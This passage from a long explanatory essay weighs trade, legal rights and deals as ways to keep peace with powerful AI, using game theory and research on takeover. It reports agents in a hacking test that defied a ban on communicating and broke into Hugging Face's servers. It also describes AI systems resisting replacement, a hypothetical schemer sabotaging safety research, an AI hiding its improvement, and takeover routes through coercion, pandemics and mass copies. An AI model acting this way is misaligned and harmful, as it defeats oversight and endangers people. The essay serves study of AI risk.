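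Trade may also fail to keep the peace if both sides can foresee its end. In the article's appendix, two sides cooperate in a game of only three rounds. Attacking a peaceful opponent yields 10, while honest trade yields 4 a round, or 12 in all. But the 10 is the attacker's total for the whole game, so an attacker loses anything it has already earned from trade. If it could keep those earnings, it could trade honestly for two rounds, collect 8, and then gain another 10 by attacking. Each side would foresee this and attack at the start. Salib and Goldstein state in a footnote that cooperation requires a game with no fixed last round. An AI that could predict when human labour would become worthless to it could foresee the last round.

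Proponents cite human history as evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review of research on trade and conflict found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. This evidence makes the idea credible for humans, who need one another's labour and can't copy themselves. Whether it applies to AI depends on how far AI systems share those limits.

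### What happens if humans and AI already depend on each other?

*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, extends the model. Salib and Goldstein start with two separate parties, but by the time a human-level AI appears, it may already be running supply chains and power grids. *From Conflict to Coexistence* therefore changes the payoffs to reflect two degrees of dependence and keeps the game to a single round. The AI's payoff again comes first:

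| | Both attack | Only the AI attacks | Only humans attack | Both ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate parties** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |
| **Moderate dependence** | 500 / 500 | 4,000 / 0 | 0 / 3,000 | 3,500 / 3,500 |
| **Deep dependence** | 500 / 500 | 3,000 / 0 | 0 / 2,000 | 4,000 / 4,000 |

With moderate dependence, the AI helps to manage supply chains and energy, while humans still run the power stations and data centres. Humans would now prefer peace if they could count on it, since they get 3,500 from peace and 3,000 from attacking. The AI still gets more from attacking (4,000) than from peace (3,500). Humans can work this out, so they attack as well, and war is the only stable outcome despite the trade.

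With deep dependence, the AI relies heavily on people to maintain and expand data centres and to extract raw materials. Peace is now worth more to both sides than a surprise attack, so it becomes a stable outcome alongside war. On these numbers, the AI prefers peace if it thinks humans are more than one-third likely to keep it, and humans prefer peace if they think the AI is more than 20 per cent likely to do so.

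These payoffs are as invented as the originals, but they illustrate how the AI's dependence on people restrains it. Its gain from a surprise attack falls from 4,000 to 3,000 because it needs people to keep its machines running. Human dependence on the AI only makes humans more reluctant to shut it down. People who want trade to keep the peace therefore have a reason to keep power stations, mines and data-centre maintenance in human hands, as someone planning a defence would also advise.

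### Barnett's case for granting AI systems freedom

The researcher Matthew Barnett makes a related proposal in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expects that AI systems with goals of their own will appear before any of them could take over the world. Since their owners could change or delete them, such systems would try to escape or ask for freedom. If people responded only with tighter control, the systems would have good reason to hide their goals, and people would have to keep outwitting ever more capable opponents. An AI that could lawfully earn money and spend it on its own projects would have less reason to hide its goals. Barnett also thinks little would be lost by granting this freedom if AI systems turned out to share human goals, because they could donate their income to people.

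He would eventually grant AI systems more than Salib and Goldstein would. His long-term aim is to give them many of the rights of adult humans, including ownership of themselves. He also offers a moral argument, which Salib and Goldstein set aside. He reasons that if satisfying preferences is what matters morally, it is arbitrary to put human preferences above those of equally sophisticated AI systems. This argument would count against any human claim to stay in charge, but someone could reject it and still accept his safety argument.

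A commenter on Barnett's essay objects that mistrust would continue wherever the law drew the line. Letting AIs own property would not end it, just as handing burglars money would not end burglary. An AI that may not own property will look for ways round that rule. If the law lets it own property but forbids it to cause an epidemic, it will look for ways round that ban if an epidemic would serve its goals.

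Barnett replies that different goals need not lead to conflict. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that wars between rational parties result from failures to strike a bargain. Barnett argues that even an AI with human-level ability that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible would do better to buy and manufacture them than to steal them and risk deactivation. He concedes that the argument fails for an AI that values theft for its own sake, but he thinks such goals would be rare.

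The commenter answers that most people obey the law largely because they want to fit in, and AI systems may have no such wish. The commenter imagines an AI that could double its wealth by causing an epidemic that killed its business partners, with a 40 per cent chance of being caught and losing everything. On average, the AI would still end up with 1.2 times its original wealth. The crime would be profitable on average until the chance of being caught reached 50 per cent. Negotiation might not help, because the AI could demand money for not causing the epidemic and then demand more.

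If AI systems own property, a court can punish them by confiscating it, which is an advantage over a world where they have nothing to lose. But the threat of confiscation works only if investigators can detect the crime and someone can enforce the judgment against an AI that resists. Barnett's legal order therefore needs some of the same abilities as defence.

### Would humans still have anything to sell?

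Trade gives an AI a lasting reason for peace only while people have something it wants. Once it had bought the land and materials it needed, the only thing left for people to sell it would be their labour. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems eventually to do every useful task more efficiently than people, but argue that trade could continue because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by spending time on it. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour should pay an accountant $300 to prepare her tax return even if she could do it herself in half an hour, because she could earn $500 in that time.

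Suppose an AI can make 100 designs or 100 repairs an hour, and a human can make 1 design or 5 repairs. The AI is better at both. But the AI gives up one design for each repair it makes, while the human gives up only a fifth of a design. Both therefore gain if they trade at any rate between 0.2 and 1 design per repair. At a rate of 0.5, the human does 5 repairs in an hour and receives 2.5 designs, compared with the 1 design she could have made herself. The AI gives her 2.5 designs but saves three minutes of repair work, in which it can make 5 designs.

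The human can't earn more than 5 designs an hour, however well she bargains, because above a price of 1 the AI would do the repairs itself. Keeping her alive also takes land and energy. If the AI could use these to produce more than 5 designs an hour, it would gain more by taking them than by trading with her, even if she worked for nothing. At a price of 0.5, the AI gains only 2.5 designs an hour from the trade, so it would gain more by taking the land and energy if they could produce more than that. Losses from a fight would raise both thresholds.

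Property rights would not fully solve this problem even if the AI respected them. The AI could lawfully outbid people for land and energy until a day's wages no longer bought a day's food. People with only their labour to sell could then go hungry, while landowners could live on rent.

Improvements in the AI's abilities can help or harm the human. If it learned to make 1,000 designs an hour but still only 100 repairs, it would give up 10 designs for each repair it made, and the human could earn up to 50 designs an hour by trading repairs. Salib and Goldstein have this case in mind when they argue that a more capable AI may gain more from trade. If the AI became ten times better at both tasks, the most she could earn would stay at 5 designs an hour, while the AI could probably make more productive use of the land and energy she lives on.

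Whether trade would protect humans depends on which resource limits the AI. Salib and Goldstein note that time is unlikely to be the limit, since an AI can run many copies of itself at once. If the limit is computer chips, humans wouldn't be competing with the AI for them, and it might pay well for human work that frees chips for better uses. If the limit is energy, humans would be using up what the AI needs most, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

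They reply that a very capable AI might remove the limit, for example by building working fusion reactors. They also suggest that robots may remain clumsy at delicate work, that training data for some tasks may be scarce, and that AI systems trained on human writing might prefer people to do certain jobs. All this could keep trade worthwhile for longer, perhaps much longer, but it doesn't ensure that human labour will always be worth more to an AI than the resources people need to live.

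### Can an AI system be a party to a bargain?

A contract is useful only to a party that will still want the payment when it arrives. Salib and Goldstein write that today's AI systems are only beginning to pursue goals over time. They cite experiments in which AI models resisted replacement as evidence that some already protect their goals. But in at least one of these experiments, the researchers had supplied the goal, as in the renewable-energy test described earlier. Resistance during a single task doesn't show that a system has interests that would last through years of trade.

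Salib and Goldstein expect this to change because systems that carry out long plans would be more profitable, and companies are trying to build them. They also think nobody needs to settle what an AI really wants, since only its behaviour matters. But a deceptive system would control its behaviour to mislead people.

Retraining creates a harder problem, because a company that could retrain an AI after signing a contract with it could erase the goal for which the AI had agreed to work. The law would have to limit retraining to give the AI a reason to agree. But developers also use retraining to correct dangerous goals, so these limits could prevent people from making the AI safer.

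Salib and Goldstein treat millions of copies of an AI system as one party if they have identical goals and can coordinate. This simplifies their game-theory model but makes penalties hard to apply. If a court fined only the copy that broke the law, that copy would lose little because the others would keep working towards the same goals. The court would have to hold all copies liable for what any of them did, and would need to know how many there were and where they were running. Salib and Goldstein propose requiring AI systems to keep records of their computing and give regulators copies of their parameters. This would help, but the court still couldn't reach an escaped copy that ignored these duties.

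If the copies don't coordinate, the model needs many players instead of two. Almost all of them might benefit from peace, but one with different goals or nothing to lose might still attack. A peace treaty with most AI systems would reduce the number of likely attackers, but people would still need protection from the rest.

### Who would grant the rights, and could they backfire?

Legislatures would have to grant these rights, because judges are unlikely to ignore the rule that AI systems are property, and companies have little reason to give their obsolete systems bank accounts. Barnett expects the idea to be very unpopular at first. Granting the rights would also reduce the return on building AI, because companies would have to share what their systems earn instead of keeping all of it. Firms could respond by moving to countries without such laws. An AI might then have property rights in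 one country and be legally owned in another, and humanity would not be a single player, as it is in the model.

The most direct objection is that rights could make a dangerous AI more dangerous. It could trade peacefully, spend the profits on computing power, weapons or political influence, and attack once it was sure to win. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights will almost certainly attack anyway, so at worst rights delay the conflict, though a later conflict could be much deadlier.

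The strength of this argument depends on how much conflict the rights prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans would lose 60 per cent of conflicts with the AI as it is now, and every conflict once it had grown rich. Rights would then reduce the overall chance of defeat only if they prevented more than 40 per cent of conflicts. A reduction that large is plausible if AI systems attack mainly because they fear deletion. If the main danger comes from systems that don't weigh gains and losses, or that want something no trade can give them, rights would prevent few conflicts and could make the remaining ones worse.

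Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AI systems' legal rights to stop the systems from growing too strong. An AI would be barred from improving its own abilities without human oversight, and from investing in weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. If these rules failed, they expect that a frightening incident would unite people behind withdrawing the rights. But an AI that expects to lose its rights in a crisis has less reason to rely on them.

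### Do these authors think defence is unnecessary?

Legal rights and trade do not make defence unnecessary. Salib and Goldstein write that rights are not a complete solution, and that a ban on building such systems until alignment improves might be wise if it were feasible. They also recommend investing in defensive technology, as the most straightforward way to ensure that an AI keeps expecting significant losses from an attack. The technology need not be perfect. A global off switch that worked only some of the time would still make an attack risky. A system that could cripple production of the most advanced AI chips in an emergency would also make an attack risky, and using it might hurt an AI far more than it hurt people. Barnett also writes that control and rights can complement each other and that some controls are wise.

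One of Salib and Goldstein's examples shows why trade needs to be backed by defence. Suppose that a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could then expect to get 40 per cent of the total from war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more. If human defences were so weak that the AI had a 90 per cent chance of winning, the AI could expect 72 per cent from war and humans 8 per cent. Both sides could still do better through a peaceful division, but humans could keep at most 28 per cent. Defence therefore affects how much people keep in peacetime as well as whether they survive a war.

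The manual switches discussed earlier fit this scheme better than a global off switch, because they do not threaten the AI with a first strike. In the model, shutting an AI down counts as an attack on it, so a global off switch would discourage the AI from striking but also give it a reason to fear that humans will strike first.

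## Would a bargain hold if AI became the stronger side?

A bargain with AI systems would be hard to sustain if they were going to become much stronger than humans, because humans could no longer hold them to terms they had accepted while weak. Salib and Goldstein's trading game has the same payoffs in every round, but AI systems improve, and a system that gains from peace this year might gain more from dictating new terms in five years. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because a side that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep the bargain then.

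Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), analysed the problem for states. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. He gives two main reasons why rational governments may still fight. The first is that they may know things about their own strength that the other side doesn't, and have reasons to lie about them. The second is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, because no higher authority will enforce it. This second problem can lead to war even if both sides understand each other perfectly.

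In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects the rival to attack later. In 1914, for example, German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger, it would have been tempted to press its advantage, and Austria would have had to give way. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

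### A two-period example

Suppose humans and an AI divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and fighting costs nothing. Let *w*₁ be the chance that humans would win a fight now, and *w*₂ the chance that they would win one later. A fight now settles both periods, so humans can expect 2*w*₁ from it. If they keep the peace, the most the AI can give them now is the whole prize. In the second period it will give them only *w*₂, because that is all they could then expect from fighting. Humans therefore do better by striking first if

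2*w*₁ − *w*₂ > 1.

| Humans' chance of winning now | Humans' chance later | Value to humans of striking now | Most the AI can credibly offer | Can peace hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Yes |

If humans' chance of winning is 0.8 now and 0.1 later, 2*w*₁ − *w*₂ is 1.5 and peace fails, even though there is a deal both sides would accept if it were binding. Humans could take the whole prize now and 0.6 of it later, for a total of 1.6, leaving the AI 0.4. Each side could expect the same from fighting now, so if fighting destroyed anything at all, both would prefer the deal. But the AI could get 0.9 by fighting in the second period, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.4. If humans' later chance is 0.7 instead, 2*w*₁ − *w*₂ is 0.9. Humans can count on 0.7 later, so the AI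 can keep the peace by giving them 0.9 now.

The prospect of a destructive war makes peace easier, but perhaps not by enough. If humans' chance of winning fell from 0.8 in the first period to 0.1 in the second, they would still do better by striking in the first period unless war destroyed at least a third of the prize in both periods.

The example is a simple case of a condition that the political scientist Robert Powell applies to several kinds of conflict in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). If the periods continue indefinitely and both sides are patient, a war that would destroy 20 per cent of the prize becomes worthwhile for the declining side once it expects its chance of winning to drop suddenly by more than 25 percentage points. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. A shift of 70 points spread evenly over ten periods moves the balance by only 7 points at a time,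 so the two sides can adjust their terms as they go, although the declining side still ends up as weak as it would after a sudden shift.

### Strength that lasts

In the example, human strength can support cooperation instead of replacing it. If humans have a 0.8 chance of winning now, they need at least a 0.6 chance later for peace to hold. Keeping that much strength would reassure them that they could accept the later bargain. This would remove their reason to attack now, and so protect the AI too.

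Temporary strength makes peace harder to keep. Suppose humans build a weapon that works only against the present generation of AI and raises their chance of winning now from 0.8 to 0.9. For peace to hold, their chance of winning later would then have to be at least 0.8 instead of 0.6, because a fight now settles both periods. Defences that would still work against later systems are therefore more useful for keeping the peace than those that will soon be obsolete. If humans are already weak, with chances of 0.5 now and 0.1 later, they have no reason to strike, but they end up with a tenth of the prize in the second period.

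In the model, humanity is a single player that knows its chances. In practice, a first strike might mean governments shutting down the most capable AI systems while they still could, which is close to what supporters of prohibition recommend. But governments might not agree in time, or might not realise that their chances were falling. An AI with only a 0.2 chance of winning now would have good reason to hide how quickly it was improving.

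In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein argues that large, sudden shifts in power are especially likely between humans and AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with humanity's. More data and computing power predictably improve AI systems, some abilities appear abruptly as systems grow, and AI could speed up its own improvement. Countries have gone to great lengths to prevent much smaller shifts. Israel, for example, bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

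Goldstein would limit how fast AI capabilities grow and stop AI systems from improving AI systems. But an agreement to limit self-improvement, or to let humans keep an off switch, is itself an agreement about who will be stronger. Fearon describes the same difficulty with territory. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns feared he would use them to demand more. The refusal led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

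Goldstein thinks compromise on such issues is unusually difficult. A later model by Fearon, which Powell discusses, gives more reason to expect peace. If each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the two sides never fight, because the side making demands always asks for just as much as the other will accept. War becomes possible when a single concession shifts power sharply, as giving up a mountain pass might. Giving up an off switch looks like this kind of concession, since humans either can use it or can't. Rules on computing power could change in smaller steps, but humans could then give up their position gradually without ever reaching a point at which fighting was clearly better.

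An AI might also be able to commit itself in a way that states can't. The states in Fearon's model care only about what they win and lose, but an AI could value keeping its promises as an end in itself. If humans could verify this, and that the AI would still value it after becoming more capable, they could trust it to keep a bargain even when it would gain by breaking it. That would solve much of the commitment problem, but verification would require an ability to inspect an AI's goals that alignment researchers lack.

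Even without a commitment problem, the two sides could fight because they disagreed about who would win. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize and each side thought it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, each would expect to get 56 per cent of the prize from fighting, and no division could give both that much. Goldstein expects such disagreements because nobody has fought this kind of war before, tests of AI reveal little about military strength, and many people may assume that humans are certain to win. The stronger side may be unable to correct the mistake. Before their war of 1904, Japan knew much more than Russia about how well the Japanese army could fight. But Russia would not have believed Japan's claims without proof, and revealing its plans would have made them less likely to work. An AI that had found a weakness in human defences would have the same problem, because revealing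 the weakness to prove its strength would help humans fix it.

None of this applies to an AI so strong that it would lose almost nothing by fighting humans. Goldstein excludes such systems because, he says, models of strategic conflict don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to humans stepping on ant-hills. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war*, his introduction to the paper on the discussion site LessWrong, thinks this is the case that matters, and sees AI catastrophe as less like a rival than like a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. But an AI would probably pass through a period of moderate strength first, and what humans kept or gave up then could affect how one-sided a later conflict would be.

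### Could defences provoke an attack?

Strength can also frighten the other side. In a security dilemma, each side arms to protect itself, but neither can be sure the other's weapons are only defensive. Both keep arming, and eventually one may attack out of fear. An AI system that knows humans can destroy it might strike first even if it would have preferred peace.

Fearon distinguishes the security dilemma from the commitment problem. In the usual account of a security dilemma, distrust comes from uncertainty about motives, so better information could reduce it. Humans could learn to inspect AI systems' goals, and could give the systems evidence of human intentions. Neither would be enough to solve a commitment problem, because one can arise even when each side knows exactly what the other wants.

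A defence is especially dangerous if it works much better for whoever moves first. Suppose each side has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40 per cent chance if it waits. Suppose also that each side loses 5 per cent of the prize's value by fighting. Each can expect 55 per cent from a surprise attack, and a peaceful division would have to give both at least that much, which is impossible. If moving first gives no advantage, each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and expects 45 per cent from war. A peaceful division can then satisfy both, with 10 per cent of the prize to spare.

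Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. Even in 1914, when European leaders believed strongly in attacking first, the advantage mainly made other disputes harder to settle.

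The global off switch discussed earlier would create such an advantage if the AI could disable it in a surprise attack, because by waiting, humans would risk losing the switch and the AI would risk being switched off. Manual switches, stores of food and offline copies of important records protect people without helping them attack.

The distinction isn't perfect, because protection can make threats easier to carry out. A country with large reserves can shut down its own networks with less harm, so an AI might interpret stockpiling as preparation for a shutdown. Governments could make the threat less alarming by publishing the conditions for a shutdown and requiring several bodies to agree that the conditions had been met. But such rules would also slow the response to a real attack.

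Gruetzemacher argues that containment can deter AI systems from attempting a takeover, but only if the threat is credible. If society could not survive the damage from the most severe measures, an AI might doubt that officials would order them. His argument is theoretical, and no one has tested whether a capable AI would respond this way. He also notes that systems that know they will soon be replaced may take large risks, so the threat might not deter them.

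Deterrence is also better at preventing an all-out attack than at securing a fair bargain. If an AI is about to take everything, humans have little to lose by starting a damaging shutdown. But suppose humans think they deserve 0.6 of the prize, the AI offers them 0.2, and they could expect only 0.1 from fighting. Both sides know humans would do better to accept, so a threat to fight for the rest is hard to believe. A patient enough AI could therefore avoid triggering the threat by demanding a little more each time.

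A defence can also become so expensive that war looks cheaper. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. Powell shows that this can happen even if the balance of power is stable and deterrence works. In his model, if two patient sides together spend 25 per cent of all resources on arms every year and a war would destroy only 20 per cent, at least one of them prefers war. This is an argument for defences that cost little to maintain, such as physical switches, over a permanent arms race with AI.

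### What could hold a stronger AI to its word?

If humans cannot remain as strong as AI, they might rely on other means, such as courts, to enforce a bargain. But courts would need help to enforce a judgment against a stronger AI, and other AI systems might be the only parties strong enough to help.

A reputation for honesty is valuable because other parties can refuse to deal with a cheat. The threat of refusal works well among merchants who expect to meet again. Fearon points out that repeated dealings cannot keep the peace between the gunslingers in his example, because a dead man cannot retaliate in the next round. Similarly, humans could not punish an AI that had permanently removed them from power. Its reputation would restrain it only if it still needed other parties who cared how it had treated humans, perhaps because they feared they would be next.

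Mutual dependence means that an attack would harm both sides, but an AI that needed people to run its power stations could end its dependence by building robots. It might agree not to, so that humans would have less reason to attack it. Fearon identifies this reasoning in older diplomacy, where states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. An AI could similarly leave electricity supply or chip production under human control. Unlike a promise of good behaviour, this would raise humans' later chance of winning, *w*₂, and the AI could not easily reverse it without humans noticing.

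Rivalry among AI systems could also protect people. Goldstein suggests building systems with very different designs so that they would find it hard to act together. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate. Each system would hold back because of the risk from the others, or the risk of going first. This restraint would disappear if the systems learned to coordinate. Two strong AI systems could also settle their differences at humans' expense, as great powers have often done with smaller countries.

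Wars between countries often stay limited because both sides recognise the same boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. Each side respects these limits partly because it expects the other to retaliate in kind. Goldstein observes that AI systems may have no civilians or cities to protect, and their data centres may be in human cities. He therefore suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to defend. The border might help contain a war, but the territory would also give the AI a base from which to grow stronger.

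### Deals with AI systems that will soon be obsolete

Some AI systems will never become the stronger side, because better ones will replace them first. *Making deals with early schemers*, published in 2025 by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, proposes bargaining with these systems. A schemer is an AI that pretends to cooperate with its developers while secretly working against them. A schemer is "early" if it has at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future, either by itself or through a successor.

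The proposal describes a fictional company in 2028 that has automated its programming with a system called CoCo-Q. The system would like to take power but knows it would fail, so it mostly does its work and occasionally sabotages safety research. Nobody notices, and nine months later the company deploys a more capable misaligned system, which eventually takes over. CoCo-Q gains nothing from the takeover unless its successor shares its goals or chooses to reward it.

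Humans could offer CoCo-Q something better, a donation to a foundation that works for its interests, in return for revealing its misalignment, ending its sabotage and pointing out security flaws. The trustees would hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI could collect only if humans stayed in control long enough to pay, which would give it a stake in preventing a later takeover.

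The commitment problem is then largely reversed. Once the AI has given up its secrets and a newer model has replaced it, humans are the stronger party and could refuse to pay. AI systems are not legal persons, so the AI cannot sue. The proposal relies on the trustees' legal duties, on choosing trustees who care about their task, and on a record of kept promises. AI developers also train systems on invented facts, and a system that knows this may suspect that the offer is invented too. Even negotiating is risky for the AI, because the company could learn that the AI is misaligned and then offer worse terms, while the AI would by default forget the conversation.

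*Making deals with early schemers* is cautiously optimistic that people can overcome these problems. A later post, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, recommends avoiding some of them by choosing deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. For example, a company could pay an AI immediately for reporting a security flaw that engineers can confirm the same day. Such a deal would be more reliable than a promise to share resources decades later, but it would cover less of what people want to know, because engineers could not check whether the AI had reported every flaw it found.

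Some long-term agreements may also be worth making early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how the future will turn out. For instance, two parties might each promise to share their gains if they come out ahead, much as people buy insurance before they know whose house will burn. Once the winner is known, it has no reason to sign. Agreeing early makes the deal possible but does not solve the commitment problem, because without enforcement the winner has no reason to keep its promise.

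These deals could give humans useful help while AI is still weak. They would not bind the more capable systems that came later, which would have made no promise and might have much better alternatives.

### Losing bargaining power without a fight

Humans could lose their bargaining power even if no AI system attacked or broke a promise. They might hand over so much work that nobody needed them any more. In the two-period example, if humans' later chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.1, the share of the prize they can demand falls by 0.6, whatever caused the change.

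*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that ignored its citizens would risk strikes, lost revenue or an army that refused orders. If AI systems did the work, generated the revenue and staffed the army, the government could ignore its citizens at much less risk. No AI system would need to plot against anyone, because companies and ministries that used more AI would outcompete those that used less, and each decision to replace people with AI could look sensible by itself.

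People could keep some power through ownership and votes, but aligning AI systems with their individual owners would not be enough by itself to secure it. If the systems did what their owners wanted, shareholders and citizens could use them to protect their own interests, and the systems could warn them about any loss of influence. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work but still have incomes and considerable political power. However, they live in societies that depend on other people's work, and many people own no shares in anything. An AI that does what its owner wants may also help that owner disregard everyone else.

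Oil-rich countries offer a partial comparison, since their governments can raise money without taxing most of their citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on its citizens for revenue, at least if the institutions existed beforehand. Norway is weaker evidence about AI, because its government still needs Norwegians to run the hospitals, courts and army.

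Another reply is that a slow process gives people time to notice and change course, but Gruetzemacher is less confident. He calls a loss of control over several years "slow capture", in which people become dependent on AI, lose their skills and let oversight weaken. He classes this as accidental, so deterrence would not prevent it. He also warns that people may become unable to decide collectively to switch the systems off. Manual controls would then be useful only if governments still had reasons to listen to citizens who asked for them to be used.

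## What would human defences have to withstand?

How strong human defences must be depends on what a hostile AI system would try to do. Killing everyone would be much harder than taking control, which would be much harder than breaking into a company's computers. AI agents (autonomous AI programs) did this last thing several times in 2026. As far as anyone knows, none has tried to overpower humanity, so the evidence on the largest threats consists of scenarios and arguments.

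### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) is a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy. The researchers tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined three ways an AI system might try to cause extinction: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate. They defined extinction as the death of every human being, so a disaster that spared a few thousand people did not count.

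Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explains the findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Even an AI that could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably fail to kill everyone, because people live in too many places and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. Disease is a more serious threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, but several pathogens together might kill more. Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to hunt them down. Ordinary global warming would leave some regions habitable. An AI that manufactured huge amounts of the most potent greenhouse gases might leave none, but it would need a large chemical industry and would have to hide what the factories were for. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises the findings by ranking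 pandemics first and describing nuclear war and climate change as unlikely routes to extinction.

Vermeer lists four conditions that an AI would have to meet to cause human extinction. It would have to aim for extinction and control physical systems that could cause it, such as launch sites or chemical plants. It would have to get people to help it and hide its plans for long enough to succeed. It would also have to survive without human maintainers, because the people who run power stations and replace broken parts would be dying before it had found all the survivors.

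People could therefore prevent extinction by blocking any one of the four conditions. For now, they don't have to do anything to block the last one, because AI systems still depend on people to keep their machines running.

The RAND result is somewhat reassuring about extinction, but not about lesser disasters. Its three researchers found no conclusive extinction scenario, but one may still exist, and MIRI would reply that a superintelligence could use methods no human has thought of. According to The Sociable, the study also found that AI could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

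### Taking control

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that RAND's scenarios leave out the most important step, in which an AI first takes control. Killing people would then be easy. The AI could order part of the population to kill the rest, or have a small group build weapons on a false pretext. It would not need to hurry, because humans who had permanently lost control could not stop it later.

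An AI can take control of people without killing many of them if it can threaten something they can't do without. Criminals already make such threats on a small scale. In 2021, hackers locked computers belonging to Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the American east coast. The company shut down its pipeline as a precaution and paid the hackers about $4.4 million. An AI that could lock the computers behind a country's electricity, payments and hospitals all at once could demand much more than money.

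Coercion would also let an AI keep its human technicians working, whereas an AI that killed them would have to maintain its own machines. But a threat reveals that there is an enemy, and people may find the AI's computers and disconnect them before it can act. The AI would therefore need enough control over essential services to make disconnecting it look worse than obeying. Ensuring that some humans survive would not prevent such coercion, so defences would also have to let people refuse a demand and live through the consequences.

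In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could win such a contest without being cleverer than humans. Earlier arguments usually involved a single superintelligence with inventions far beyond human science. His argument requires only AI systems that have roughly human skills, share the aim of disempowering humanity, and are about as numerous as humans, a combination he calls "a civilization-level problem".

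The number of AI copies could grow very quickly because training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year. The computing used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year, which is close to Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing, there would be about 3 million copies, still more than the number of people in any army.

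Even without bodies, the copies could earn money, hire people and persuade others to help. Their greatest weakness is that they run on computers that people own and can switch off. Karnofsky therefore expects such systems to set up computers that humans could not easily reach. His argument also assumes that the copies would act together. In 2022 nobody knew whether large numbers of AI agents would cooperate without being told to, but in July 2026 some did.

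### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its internal network (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were its own agents.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw doesn't allow this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

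OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were not permitted to communicate with each other, but about 1,200 found a way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

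According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code, and took passwords and keys for several other services. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and software that its customers download.

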